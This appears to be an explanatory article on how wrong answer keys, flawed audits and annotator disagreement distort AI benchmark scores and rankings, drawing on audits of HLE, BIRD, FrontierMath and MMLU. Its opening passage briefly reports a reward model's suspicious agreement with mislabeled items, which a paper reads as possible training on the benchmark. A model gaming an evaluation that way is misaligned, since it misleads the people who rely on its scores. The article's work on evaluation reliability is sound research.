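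A model can match wrong keys unusually often if its developer trained it on the benchmark, or on data with the same mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses patterns in many models' answers to find suspect labels. One reward model (a model that scores other models' responses during training) agreed with the labels flagged as wrong 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The paper describes this as consistent with training on the benchmark or excessive tuning to it. By the formula above, a 40-point difference in agreement adds 2 points to a model's lead if 5% of the keys are wrong and 8 points if 20% are.

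Results on RVL-CDIP suggest that a program can reproduce most of a test set's wrong labels. Larson and Leach estimate that about 10.5% of the dataset's labels are wrong, yet the highest published accuracy is 98.8%. If the test set has the same share of errors, a program that identified every document correctly would score only 89.5%. To reach 98.8%, a program would have to reproduce nearly nine tenths of the wrong labels. It could learn to do so because the training documents have similar errors, and 35.2% of the test documents have a near-duplicate in the training set. A language model that never saw the training set would lack this advantage and could score lower than a worse program that was trained on it.

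False credit also explains why a score can barely change after a thorough correction. *Hard or Mislabeled?* rescored one model on 4,767 difficult photographs, accepting only objects that were actually in the picture. The model gained credit for 26% of its original errors and lost it for 13% of its original successes. About one result in six changed, but the score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. A more lenient correction, which adds the newly found answers but still accepts the old wrong ones, can only raise scores and leaves in place the errors that can distort a comparison most.

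Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, tested seven programs that write reports on chest X-rays. A language model labeled each finding, in both the radiologist's report and the program's, as improved, worsened or unchanged since the last visit. It tended to label ambiguous cases "no change". A program that routinely reports no change may therefore score higher in that category, though it will score lower on improved and worsened findings. Wang, Figueredo and colleagues advise readers to look at all three scores together. The ranking of the programs barely changed when a different language model labeled the radiologists' reports, but the two models might share the same bias. A comparison with human labels on 100 cases also gave a similar ranking, which is better evidence, though from a small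 sample.

### Why more items do not help

If new items have wrong answer keys at the same rate as existing ones, the score converges on the wrong value as the test grows, and the standard error doesn't reflect this bias. The table applies this to three of the cases above.

| Items in each category | Equal categories (5% and 30% wrong keys) differ significantly | Worse model scores higher (60% against 63%) | 95% interval contains the true 80% (5% wrong keys) |
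|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64% of the time | 59% | 89% |
| 1,000 | almost always | 82% | 18% |
| 10,000 | almost always | over 99% | almost never |

The middle column assumes that 30% of items are discordant. With 60 items, an interval for the single score still contains the true score fairly often, because sampling error is larger than the error from the answer key. With 1,000 items, the interval is so narrow that it misses the true score most of the time.

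An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity in a category can solve the first formula for $p$ and recover the true accuracy on average. The same approach applies to language models used as judges. The corrected estimate is noisier than the raw score because dividing by $J$ also enlarges the sampling error. The two rates must also be right for each model separately, because one overall rate can't fix a comparison in which the answer key favors model A.

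### How many corrections would change the result

Without knowing the error rates, a reader can still count how many wrong keys it would take to overturn a result. In the invented category, only A was right on 14 items and only B on 5. A single correction can change A's lead of nine items in several ways:

| According to the original key | According to the corrected key | Change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|
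| Only A is right | Only B is right | −2 items |
| Only A is right | Neither is right | −1 |
| Neither is right | Only B is right | −1 |
| Both are right | Neither is right | 0 |

Corrections that count against B have the opposite effects. Changing five labels from A's answer to B's turns 14 to 5 into 9 to 10 and puts B ahead. If the corrected labels match neither model's answer, a tie at 5 to 5 requires nine corrections, all on items that only A had got right.

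Statistical significance disappears much sooner: one correction of the first kind is enough to raise the mid-p value from 0.041 to 0.115.

Five items are 8% of the category, which would be an unsurprising error rate. But if five wrong keys fell at random among the 60 items, the chance that all five would be among A's 14 is about 1 in 2,700, and B's answer would also have to be correct each time. Random errors are therefore very unlikely to reverse this result, though errors that systematically favor A could easily do so.

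The count also gives a worst-case range. Since one correction changes the lead by at most two items, a share $e$ of wrong keys can move the gap by at most $2e$ in either direction. With 5% wrong keys, A's 15-point lead on these 60 items could really be anywhere from 5 to 25 points, before allowing for sampling error. The width of this range depends only on the share of wrong keys, so a larger benchmark does not narrow it. A five-point lead on 1,200 items is a lead of 60 items, which 31 corrections of the first kind (2.6% of the keys) would reverse.

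Counting also shows which answer keys to check first. If each item has only one correct answer, two models that were both marked right on an item gave the same answer, so any correction affects them equally. A reviewer who cares only about the gap can skip the 31 items where both models were marked right and check the 19 where only one was and the 10 where neither was. Checking only the 14 items that A won would be unfair to A, because corrections there can only reduce its lead.

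### Random relabeling and its blind spot

Many papers test their rankings by simulating label errors. The evaluator picks an error rate, changes that share of the labels at random, rescores every model and compares the new ranking with the original. After repeating this hundreds of times, the evaluator reports how often a result held or how closely the rankings agreed. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

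Suppose the evaluator replaces 12 randomly chosen keys of the 60 in the invented category with answers that neither model gave. A's lead falls to 12 points on average, and A stays ahead in more than 99.9% of the simulations. Random changes affect both models at the same rates, so on average they multiply the gap by $J$ and preserve its direction. The test can show whether a result would hold under more random noise, but it can't detect errors that favor one model, and five wrong keys that favor the other model are enough to reverse A's lead.

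The simulation also adds new errors to labels that already contain some. If the original labels wrongly put model A ahead, A will usually stay ahead after relabeling, and the evaluator will report the wrong ranking as robust.

Items can also be assigned to the wrong category. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which a language model sorts the items by subject. The sorting was 87.1% accurate on a validation set. The paper tests whether such errors matter by reassigning up to 30% of the subject labels, leaving the answer keys unchanged, and comparing the rankings of 15 models within each of six broad subjects. In one version the changes were random, and in the other they followed the sorting model's typical confusions.

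| Subject labels changed | Rank correlation, random changes | Rank correlation, typical confusions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| 20% | 0.975 | 0.974 |
| 30% | 0.956 | 0.960 |

With 15 models, even correlations this high allow changes in rank that a reader would care about. If the top model fell to fifth place and the next four each moved up one, the correlation would be 0.964. If the first model swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down to the thirteenth and fourteenth, it would be 0.975. A rank correlation mostly reflects the large differences between strong and weak models, which label errors rarely overturn.

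*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) ranked domains by a model's predicted accuracy in each and compared the result with the true order. The rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 when the paper artificially widened the true differences between domains. For two models that are close together, the useful number is how often that pair changes places.

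Assigning items to the wrong category also makes categories look more alike. If a share $s$ of the items labeled "law" come from other subjects, A's expected lead in law becomes

$$(1-s) \times \text{lead in law} + s \times \text{lead elsewhere}.$$

If one model leads another by 15 points in law and 5 elsewhere, but 30% of the items labelled as law belong to other subjects, its lead in law appears to be 12 points. BenchHub's results show the same effect. As BenchHub added label errors, the share of model pairs whose order changed between subjects fell, although it was still 15.6% to 18.8% at the highest error rate. The errors left the models' rankings intact but removed some of the differences between categories that a breakdown is meant to show.

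Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, ran a more informative version of the test. Their benchmark has 1,880 questions about whether it makes sense to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Language models annotated what each tool does and how strongly, and a fixed rule computed the answer key from those annotations. For each of 44 models, Dong and colleagues estimated how closely its answers follow the evidence and how much evidence it takes for the model to answer yes. They then changed the recorded strength of randomly chosen tools, recomputed the answer key and repeated the analysis, 300 times for each of three conditions.

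| | Random changes | Changes like those of an outside annotator | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed | 10.7% | 15.7% | 26.0% |
| Rank correlation, following the evidence | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
| Rank correlation, evidence needed for a yes | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Average shift in the evidence needed (scale from −3 to +3) | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.39 |

The rankings hardly changed, but every model's estimate shifted in the same direction, making each model seem readier to say yes. Qwen3-32B's estimate had started just above zero, so the shift was enough to change its description from slightly reluctant to slightly too willing.

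Dong and colleagues confirmed the direction with a simulated respondent whose true value they had set to zero. After the label changes, their method estimated this value at −0.21, −0.27 and −0.44 in the three conditions. This check compares the estimate with a known truth, which relabeling alone can't do. It also supports their main finding that most models are too reluctant to say yes, since label errors like these would hide such reluctance.

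But the test can't rule out an advantage for particular models. Two of the 44 models, Qwen3.5-27B and gemma-4-31b, had also annotated the tools. If one of them misjudges a tool, the answer key may contain the same mistake, and the model's wrong answer would be marked correct. An outside model agreed with 92% of the annotations of what the tools act on. This limits the problem but doesn't rule it out, because language models can share misconceptions.

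In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) used simulated errors to examine individual pairs of systems, and so reached a much less reassuring conclusion. They estimated that 37% of the reference annotations are wrong in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-English questions into database queries. They found that, at that rate, two systems within 5.09 points of each other can't be reliably told apart. The top system can't be separated from the next 20, and the leading systems on the public leaderboard are typically only 1 to 3 points apart. Zhou and colleagues also compared the development rankings with those on BIRD's hidden test set and concluded that the two sets may share similar annotation errors. If so, a good result on the hidden set would be weaker confirmation than it seems. Agreement between the two rankings could also mean that some of the differences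 are real, and simulated random errors can't show which explanation is right.

An evaluator can make the simulation tougher by assuming that label errors favored the apparent winner. In the invented category, suppose that each of the 14 items marked correct only for A has a 20% chance of being wrongly keyed, with B's answer the correct one. The chance of five or more such errors, enough to put B ahead, is 13%. At a 30% error rate, it is 42%. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed rate, which an evaluator can learn only by checking the keys.

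## What audits of benchmark answers found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowdworkers checked them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. To test when such errors change a ranking, they removed correctly labeled photos, which raised the share of mislabeled ones, and scored models against the corrected labels. ResNet-50 beat the smaller ResNet-18 on the full set but fell behind once the share of originally mislabeled photos had risen by about 6 percentage points.

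Audits of newer and much harder benchmarks have found error rates several times as high.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced HLE, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and reviewers didn't have to verify its full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

A filter like this lets wrong keys through. If an easy question has the right key, the models answer it correctly and the organizers reject it. If it has a wrong key, the models' correct answers count as failures and the question gets in. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models fail 20% of the questions with right keys but 98% of those with wrong ones. The share of wrong keys among accepted questions is then

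$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.98}{0.05 \times 0.98 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = 0.205,$$

or four times the share among submissions.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published evidence directly conflicts with 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points at 95% confidence. It blamed the incentives behind the benchmark. For example, the answer key listed oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases don't include it. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review with AI analysis, and FutureHouse later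 released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

Phan and colleagues responded with reviews of their own, which produced lower figures.

| Auditor | Questions | What counts against an answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence conflicts with it | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | Expert disagreement | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement | about 18% |
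| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | A single expert dissents | 25% |

FutureHouse's interval runs from 25.3% to 32.7%, so sampling error can't explain the 18% figure. Most of the 11-point difference comes from the rule for combining experts' verdicts, because 7 points disappear if one dissenting expert is enough to reject an answer. The rest could come from differences in the selection of questions or the standard of evidence FutureHouse used.

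An audit's error rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how many reviewers had to object before a key was flagged. If every key in a category is right, but two reviewers working independently each wrongly reject 10% of them, a rule that requires only one objection flags 19% of the keys and a rule that requires two flags 1%. Some of the disagreement may also arise without a mistake on either side.

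A model that answers every biology and chemistry question in HLE correctly would score about 82% if 18% of the answer keys are wrong, and about 71% if FutureHouse's estimate of 29% is right.

### What revising HLE changed

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale separately, several AI models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. For faulty questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, models proposed more, and in-house experts settled on a final version. The review left 668 items unchanged (27%) and revised 1,143 (46%). The experts couldn't establish whether the other 689 (28%) are valid.

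Many of the revisions to HLE concern only the rationale, which doesn't affect a score, and an uncertain item may be sound, so the 73% figure is not the share of answers that are wrong. When comparing models, Zhai and colleagues therefore counted an item as revised only if its question or answer had changed. They used only text questions and averaged five runs of each.

| Model | All items, original | All items, HLE-Verified | Revised items, original | Revised items, after revision |
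|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points on the full set and by 30 to 40 on the revised items. For most models, the first gain is about 26% of the second, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text questions had a change that could affect the score. (These figures are approximate. The paper's text gives DeepSeek a gain of 10.8 points where its table gives 11.5, and the identical original scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking may be a copying error.)

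The revision didn't change the order of the models on the full set, but it changed some of the gaps. Gemini's lead over DeepSeek fell from 15.5 points to 11.8, whereas it would have grown if the errors had affected both models equally. Gemini had matched the original answers on 19% of the revised items and DeepSeek on only 8%, which accounted for about 3 points of Gemini's overall lead. After revision, Gemini led by only 1.5 points on those items. The original answers therefore seem to have favored Gemini, although some of the matches may have been right answers to questions that needed rewording.

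On the revised items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The weaker models also did surprisingly well there. DeepSeek scored 47% on the revised items, and its two overall scores imply about 33% on the rest. For Grok, the figures are 43% and about 24%. One possible explanation is that many of the revised items are easy questions that passed HLE's admission filter only because their answer keys were wrong. Another is that the revised keys lean toward the answers AI models tend to give, since models took part in the revision. The scores can't separate these explanations, but experts could by answering a random sample of the revised items without seeing any model's answer.

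### Errors by subject

Zhai and colleagues also give results by subject for the items that failed their first check. More than 92% of these items in mathematics and in biology and medicine had valid questions, but 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine were wrong. In physics, engineering, the humanities and social science, experts could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers, and most of the others were uncertain rather than wrong. These percentages exclude the 668 items that passed the first check, so they aren't error rates for whole subjects.

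On the revised items, scores rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science. The original scores on those items therefore understated models' ability more in biology than in chemistry.

Errors are even more unevenly spread across the subjects in MMLU. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain an error, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A low virology score on the original MMLU is therefore very weak evidence that a model is bad at virology.

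FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is divided by difficulty rather than by subject. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the corrections made a month later. The table shows these corrections alongside the original sizes given by the wiki systems-analysis.ru.

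| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The error rates in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and in the lower tiers are too close to show that either group had more errors. But Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers. Tier 4 therefore lost 14% of its problems. With the 43 that remain, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points in either direction.

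HLE also has a smaller successor, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses it in the firm's current index and lists the original HLE as a legacy test. Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, so each category has 500 questions and a 95% margin of about 4 points at a score of 50%. But a change in a model's score from HLE to HLE-Diamond reflects the new mix of questions as well as any corrections.

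### Database queries and the BIRD leaderboard

The largest changes in ranking come from an audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, two text-to-SQL benchmarks, which test how well AI systems write database queries in SQL. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 263 of the 498 items (52.8%) in Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items with public answers (62.8%).

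An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model ran test queries on the database to check each item, then wrote a report. Two human reviewers independently checked every item it flagged, and all four authors discussed any disagreements. The reviewers also searched for similar errors in items that the agent had passed. In the BIRD subset, 58% of the faulty items had a query based on a misreading of the data or its structure. About 30% had an ambiguous question, and some items had several problems. One question, for example, was about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query also counted kindergarten.

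An earlier audit of the same subset, by a team at the company Arcwise, had found only 161 faulty items, or 32%. The agent found 138 of those and 90 others. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in a similar situation, and their formula gives a total of

$$\frac{228 \times 161}{138} = 266$$

faulty items, very close to the 263 that Jin and Zhu found. The formula assumes that the two searches were independent. In practice, both probably found the obvious errors and missed the same subtle ones, so the true total may be higher.

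Jin and Zhu then drew 100 random items from the full development set of 1,534 and corrected the 48 that were faulty. They tested all the open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce, 16 in total, on both the original and corrected versions. The corrections gave an agent credit on 16.4 more items and removed it on 8.0, on average.

| Agent | Rank on original items | Rank on corrected items |
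|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.32, whereas the original order on these 100 items correlated at 0.85 with the order on the full development set.

### How much 100 items can show

GSR fell nine places after the correction, even though it answered about two more items correctly. The agents' original scores were close together, so small differences could move an agent many places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. GenaSQL ended at 81% after a published relative gain of 26.6%, so it started at 64%, and MAC-SQL's relative gain of 29.3% fits a rise from 58% to 75%. Sixth and fourteenth place were therefore only six items apart on the original set. If two agents disagree on 25% of items, the gap between their scores on 100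 items has a standard error of 5 points, so the order in the middle of the table was largely arbitrary even before the correction.

The correlation of 0.32 is also imprecise. With 16 agents, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.7.

However, both versions use the same 100 items, so the choice of items can't explain why the order changed. Some changes are also large. For example, the lead of CHESS over SFT CodeS-15B, a model specialized for SQL, grew from 6 points on the original items to 29 on the corrected ones. Jin and Zhu list the items on which each result changed, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for this 23-point change. The change is therefore more than three standard errors from zero (p = 0.0007). But this pair combines the largest gain and the largest loss among 16 agents, which form 120 pairs. Holm's correction for 120 comparisons would require the smallest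 p-value to be no more than 0.0004, which this result narrowly misses.

According to the lists, nine of the 100 items drove the change. On each, the correction took credit from SFT CodeS-15B and gave it to CHESS, which moved the gap by two items. On two of the nine, SFT CodeS-15B had wrongly left out the same keyword as the human annotators. On six others, the correction also changed the wording of the question or its background notes, so CHESS may have gained partly because it handled the clearer wording better.

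Two reasonable corrections of the same items can also produce noticeably different rankings. When human experts corrected only the SQL queries on these items and left the questions unchanged, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from the fully corrected items.

The audit gives strong evidence that errors affect some BIRD agents much more than others, but only weak evidence about which agent is best. With 100 items and 25% disagreement, the minimum detectable gap is 14 points, so even the six-point difference between first and fifth place on the corrected items could easily be chance. Correcting 500 items would reduce the minimum detectable gap to about 6 points. The sample also has only 10 challenging items, too few to split the results by difficulty.

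### When models help with the audit

AI models make these audits affordable. Jin and Zhu's agent cost 44 cents per item on the BIRD subset, and 83% of its flags there were valid. But if reviewers look mainly at items where a model's answer differs from the answer key, they will miss wrong keys that match the model's answer.

Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, and two models are equally good. On those 100 items, each model gives the correct answer 50 times, matches the wrong key 30 times and makes some other mistake 20 times, independently of the other model. Before any corrections, neither model has an advantage. Reviewers then check every item where model A disagrees with the key and correct all the errors they find.

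| Wrongly keyed items | Number | Credit for A after the audit | Credit for B after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disagreed with the key, and reviewers corrected it | 70 | 50 | 35 |
| A matched the key, and nobody checked it | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 44 |

The audit has given A a lead of 36 items, or 3.6 points on the whole benchmark, even though every correction was right. Having human reviewers make the final decision wouldn't prevent this, because they never see the 30 items that A matched.

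Jin and Zhu reduced the problem by searching beyond the agent's flags and including Arcwise's findings. These sources supplied 35 of the 263 faulty items, so relying on the agent alone would have missed at least 13% of them. In HLE-Verified, experts assessed every item whether or not a model disagreed with the key, which protects better against the problem. But Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on the team that develops the Qwen models, and they tested a Qwen model on the revised benchmark. Its 34-point gain on the revised items was in the middle of the range, which gives no sign that the revision favored it over the other models. This comparison can't detect a bias toward answers that all the models share.

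An evaluator can lower the risk by using models from several developers as auditors and leaving those models out of the final comparison. If that isn't possible, human experts should also check a random sample of the items the auditing models accepted.

### Checking only the failures

Another shortcut is to review only the items that models get wrong. In early 2026, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently. The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, mostly tests that reject working code. This is evidence that strong models were losing points unfairly, and it means that at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. But the 59.4% rate can't be extended to the other 362 tasks. This kind of review would also rarely catch tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

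Reviewing only failures can raise scores but never lower them. If Jin and Zhu had audited BIRD this way, the average agent would have gained 16.4 points instead of 8.4. The excess would also have varied from agent to agent. In the full audit, MAC-SQL lost credit on only 3 items, while Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL each lost it on 14, so a review of failures alone would have inflated those two agents' scores by 11 points relative to MAC-SQL's.

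### Dropping uncertain items

Auditors often remove items whose answers they can't settle, and the removed items aren't a random sample. Zhai and colleagues revised items only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can verify an answer objectively. They set aside most of the doubtful items in engineering and the humanities. A benchmark made up of only the 668 unchanged and 1,143 revised items would therefore contain much less engineering and humanities, and would keep the questions whose answers are easiest to confirm.

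Removing uncertain items can therefore change what a category score measures. Suppose a humanities category has 60 items, 40 of which have uncertain answer keys. If model A gets 70% of the clear items and 40% of the uncertain ones, and model B gets 60% of both, B leads by 10 points on the full category and A leads by 10 points on the filtered one. The first result depends on doubtful keys, and the second covers only 20 items and a narrower skill. An evaluator should report both, along with the number of items removed from each category. If the two results disagree, the data don't show which model is better at the humanities in general.

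### Checking discordant items blind

A full audit may be too much work for someone who only wants to know whether one model beats another. The smallest useful check is to have experts review the discordant items, those where only one model was marked correct, without telling them which model gave which answer.

Shared successes can't affect the gap if each question has one correct answer. In the invented law category, once experts have confirmed the answer keys for the 19 discordant items, only the 10 shared failures could still change the gap. To overcome A's nine-item lead, B would have to be right, and A wrong, on all 10. Checking fewer than a third of the 60 items has therefore made it almost impossible for wrong keys to reverse the result on these items, though sampling error remains.

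The number of checks is the number of items times the share on which the two models disagree. A 60-item category needs 18 checks if the models disagree on 30% of items, but only 5 or 6 if they are similar versions of one model and disagree on 9%. Checking only these items saves less work as the number of models grows, because some pair will disagree on almost every item. With 16 agents, the evaluator would have to choose in advance which pairs matter, or check nearly every item.

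For each discordant item, the expert should see the question and the two models' final answers in random order, without the models' names, the answer key or the original scores. The expert then decides whether the first answer is correct, the second, both or neither, or whether the question is too flawed to use. An expert who sees the key may go along with it, and one who sees the names might search harder for errors in one model's answers. Removing explanations and distinctive formatting also helps, because they can identify a model or make a wrong answer persuasive.

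Blinding helps keep reviewers' mistakes from favoring one model, though it doesn't make the reviewers accurate. If a reviewer picks the wrong answer at random on 10% of the discordant items, a true split of 14 to 5 in A's favor becomes 13.1 to 5.9 on average, so A still leads, but by a fifth less.

Anyone measuring the size of the gap should also check the items both models failed. Wrong answer keys often turn up there, because a wrong key marks both models wrong when they both give the correct answer. Claiming that A's lead is larger in law than elsewhere requires checking the other categories too, or at least a random sample of their discordant items.

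Shared successes can hide errors. Two different SQL queries can return the same result on one database even though only one is correct, and Jin and Zhu had to change the data for six items to expose such errors. When several different responses can get credit for the same item, evaluators should send a sample of the shared successes for review. To estimate how many of the benchmark's keys are wrong, they need a random sample of all the items, because neither the discordant items nor the failures are representative.

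## Labels on which careful annotators disagree

Expert reviewers can settle factual questions, such as which noble gas is rarest, but not whether a joke about someone's driving is toxic. Subjective labels like toxicity are common in safety categories such as harassment and hate speech. An evaluator has to decide whose judgment the score should reflect, and that decision can change which model scores higher.

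### Mistakes and real disagreement

Suppose annotators are labeling the comment "Nice driving, grandma" as toxic or not toxic. One clicks the wrong button, and another misses that the comment is a reply to a close friend. Both would change their labels if they looked again, so these are mistakes. Two others read everything carefully and still disagree after a second look, because one sees harmless teasing and the other sees contempt for older women. Careful annotators can also disagree about helpfulness, because some people want a short answer and others want every step explained, and about harm, for instance when a response explains how to pick a lock.

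One way to tell mistakes from disagreement is to have the same annotators label some items again a few weeks later. If annotators often change their own labels, the labels contain a lot of error or the items are unclear. If each annotator is consistent but they differ from one another, the disagreement is real.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They discarded the work of 19 people for reasons such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These criteria don't depend on what the majority thinks, whereas removing people for disagreeing with the majority would have deleted real disagreement along with the errors. The researchers say that separating sincere differences from mistakes still needs more work.

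A safety expert also labeled each conversation, and other experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce such an uneven split (about 105 conversations against 14), so the experts were probably applying a stricter standard. A safety filter that matched every expert label would score only 66% against the crowd's majority.

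### Three possible targets

An evaluator can score models against the majority label, the share of people who would choose each label, or the view of a specific group, such as older users or a company's policy team.

In an invented example, two models, C and D, label four comments. People under 55 make up 60% of adults.

| Comment | Adults who call it toxic | Under 55 | 55 and over | C's label | D's label |
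|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | not toxic | toxic |
| 2 | 55% | 75% | 25% | toxic | not toxic |
| 3 | 55% | 75% | 25% | toxic | not toxic |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% | not toxic | not toxic |

C matches the majority on three comments and D on two. But C's one miss is a comment that almost everyone finds toxic, while D's misses are comments that split people almost evenly.

| Target | C | D |
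|---|---|---|
| Majority of all adults | 75% | 50% |
| Average share of adults who agree with the model's label | 51% | 69% |
| Majority of people aged 55 and over | 25% | 100% |

None of these rankings is wrong. A platform that has to remove a comment or leave it up may want the majority label, while a company that wants to offend as few readers as possible cares more about the share of annotators who chose each label. When scores are based on these shares, the maximum is usually below 100%. Here it is 74%, because a model that always gives the majority label still disagrees with the annotators in the minority.

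Real preferences also vary by group. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK chat with two anonymous models at a time and pick the better one. Among 28 models, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first with Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth with those aged 55 and over. Between the same age groups in the UK, it fell from second to tenth. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many of the models' intervals overlap, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but Magistral ranked lower with older people in both countries.

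The same participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on which model was better overall. This may be because most everyday conversations raise no safety issue. At these rates, getting the same number of clear preferences takes about 2.6 times as many comparisons on trust, ethics and safety as on the overall question.

The number of annotators also affects which label counts as correct. Benchmark builders often use the majority vote of three annotators, but three randomly chosen adults would produce a "toxic" majority on comment 2 only 57% of the time. Scored against three-person majorities, D would still beat C on average, by 70% to 53%. C wins when scored against the true majority, but each comment would need about 45 annotators before C could be expected to win against the annotators' majority.

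Larger panels don't always rank models more accurately, though. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) constructs a case with three kinds of item, which 96%, 54% and 10% of annotators label positive. Single annotators rank two classifiers correctly, but three-person panels reverse the order. Moving from one annotator to three makes a correct answer count for 18% more on the 10% items but only 8% more on the 96% items. The worse classifier does better on the 10% items, so this change is enough to put it ahead.

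### Measuring agreement in each category

Researchers usually report how much annotators agree as a single number, and Krippendorff's alpha is a common choice. It compares the disagreement they observe with the disagreement they would expect if the labels had nothing to do with the items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

With two possible labels, $D_o$ is the share of pairs of labels *on the same item* that differ. (If some items have more labels than others, the formula weights them accordingly.) $D_e$ is the share of differing pairs when both labels come at random from the pool of all labels. If the pool has $n$ labels, of which $n_h$ are "harmful" and $n_s$ are "safe", then

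$$D_e = \frac{2\,n_h n_s}{n(n-1)}.$$

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose two annotators label a model's responses to 600 requests in ten categories, including 60 on harassment.

| | Both say harmful | Both say safe | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67% | 0.34 |
| Nine other categories | 260 | 260 | 20 | 96% | 0.93 |
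| Whole dataset | 280 | 280 | 40 | 93% | 0.87 |

For harassment, $D_o$ is 20/60 and $D_e$ is 0.504, so alpha is 0.34. Alpha for the whole dataset is 0.87, which is above the customary cutoff of 0.80, and a reader who sees only that figure would not know that the annotators disagreed on a third of the harassment items. The harassment alpha is also imprecise, since with 60 items its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

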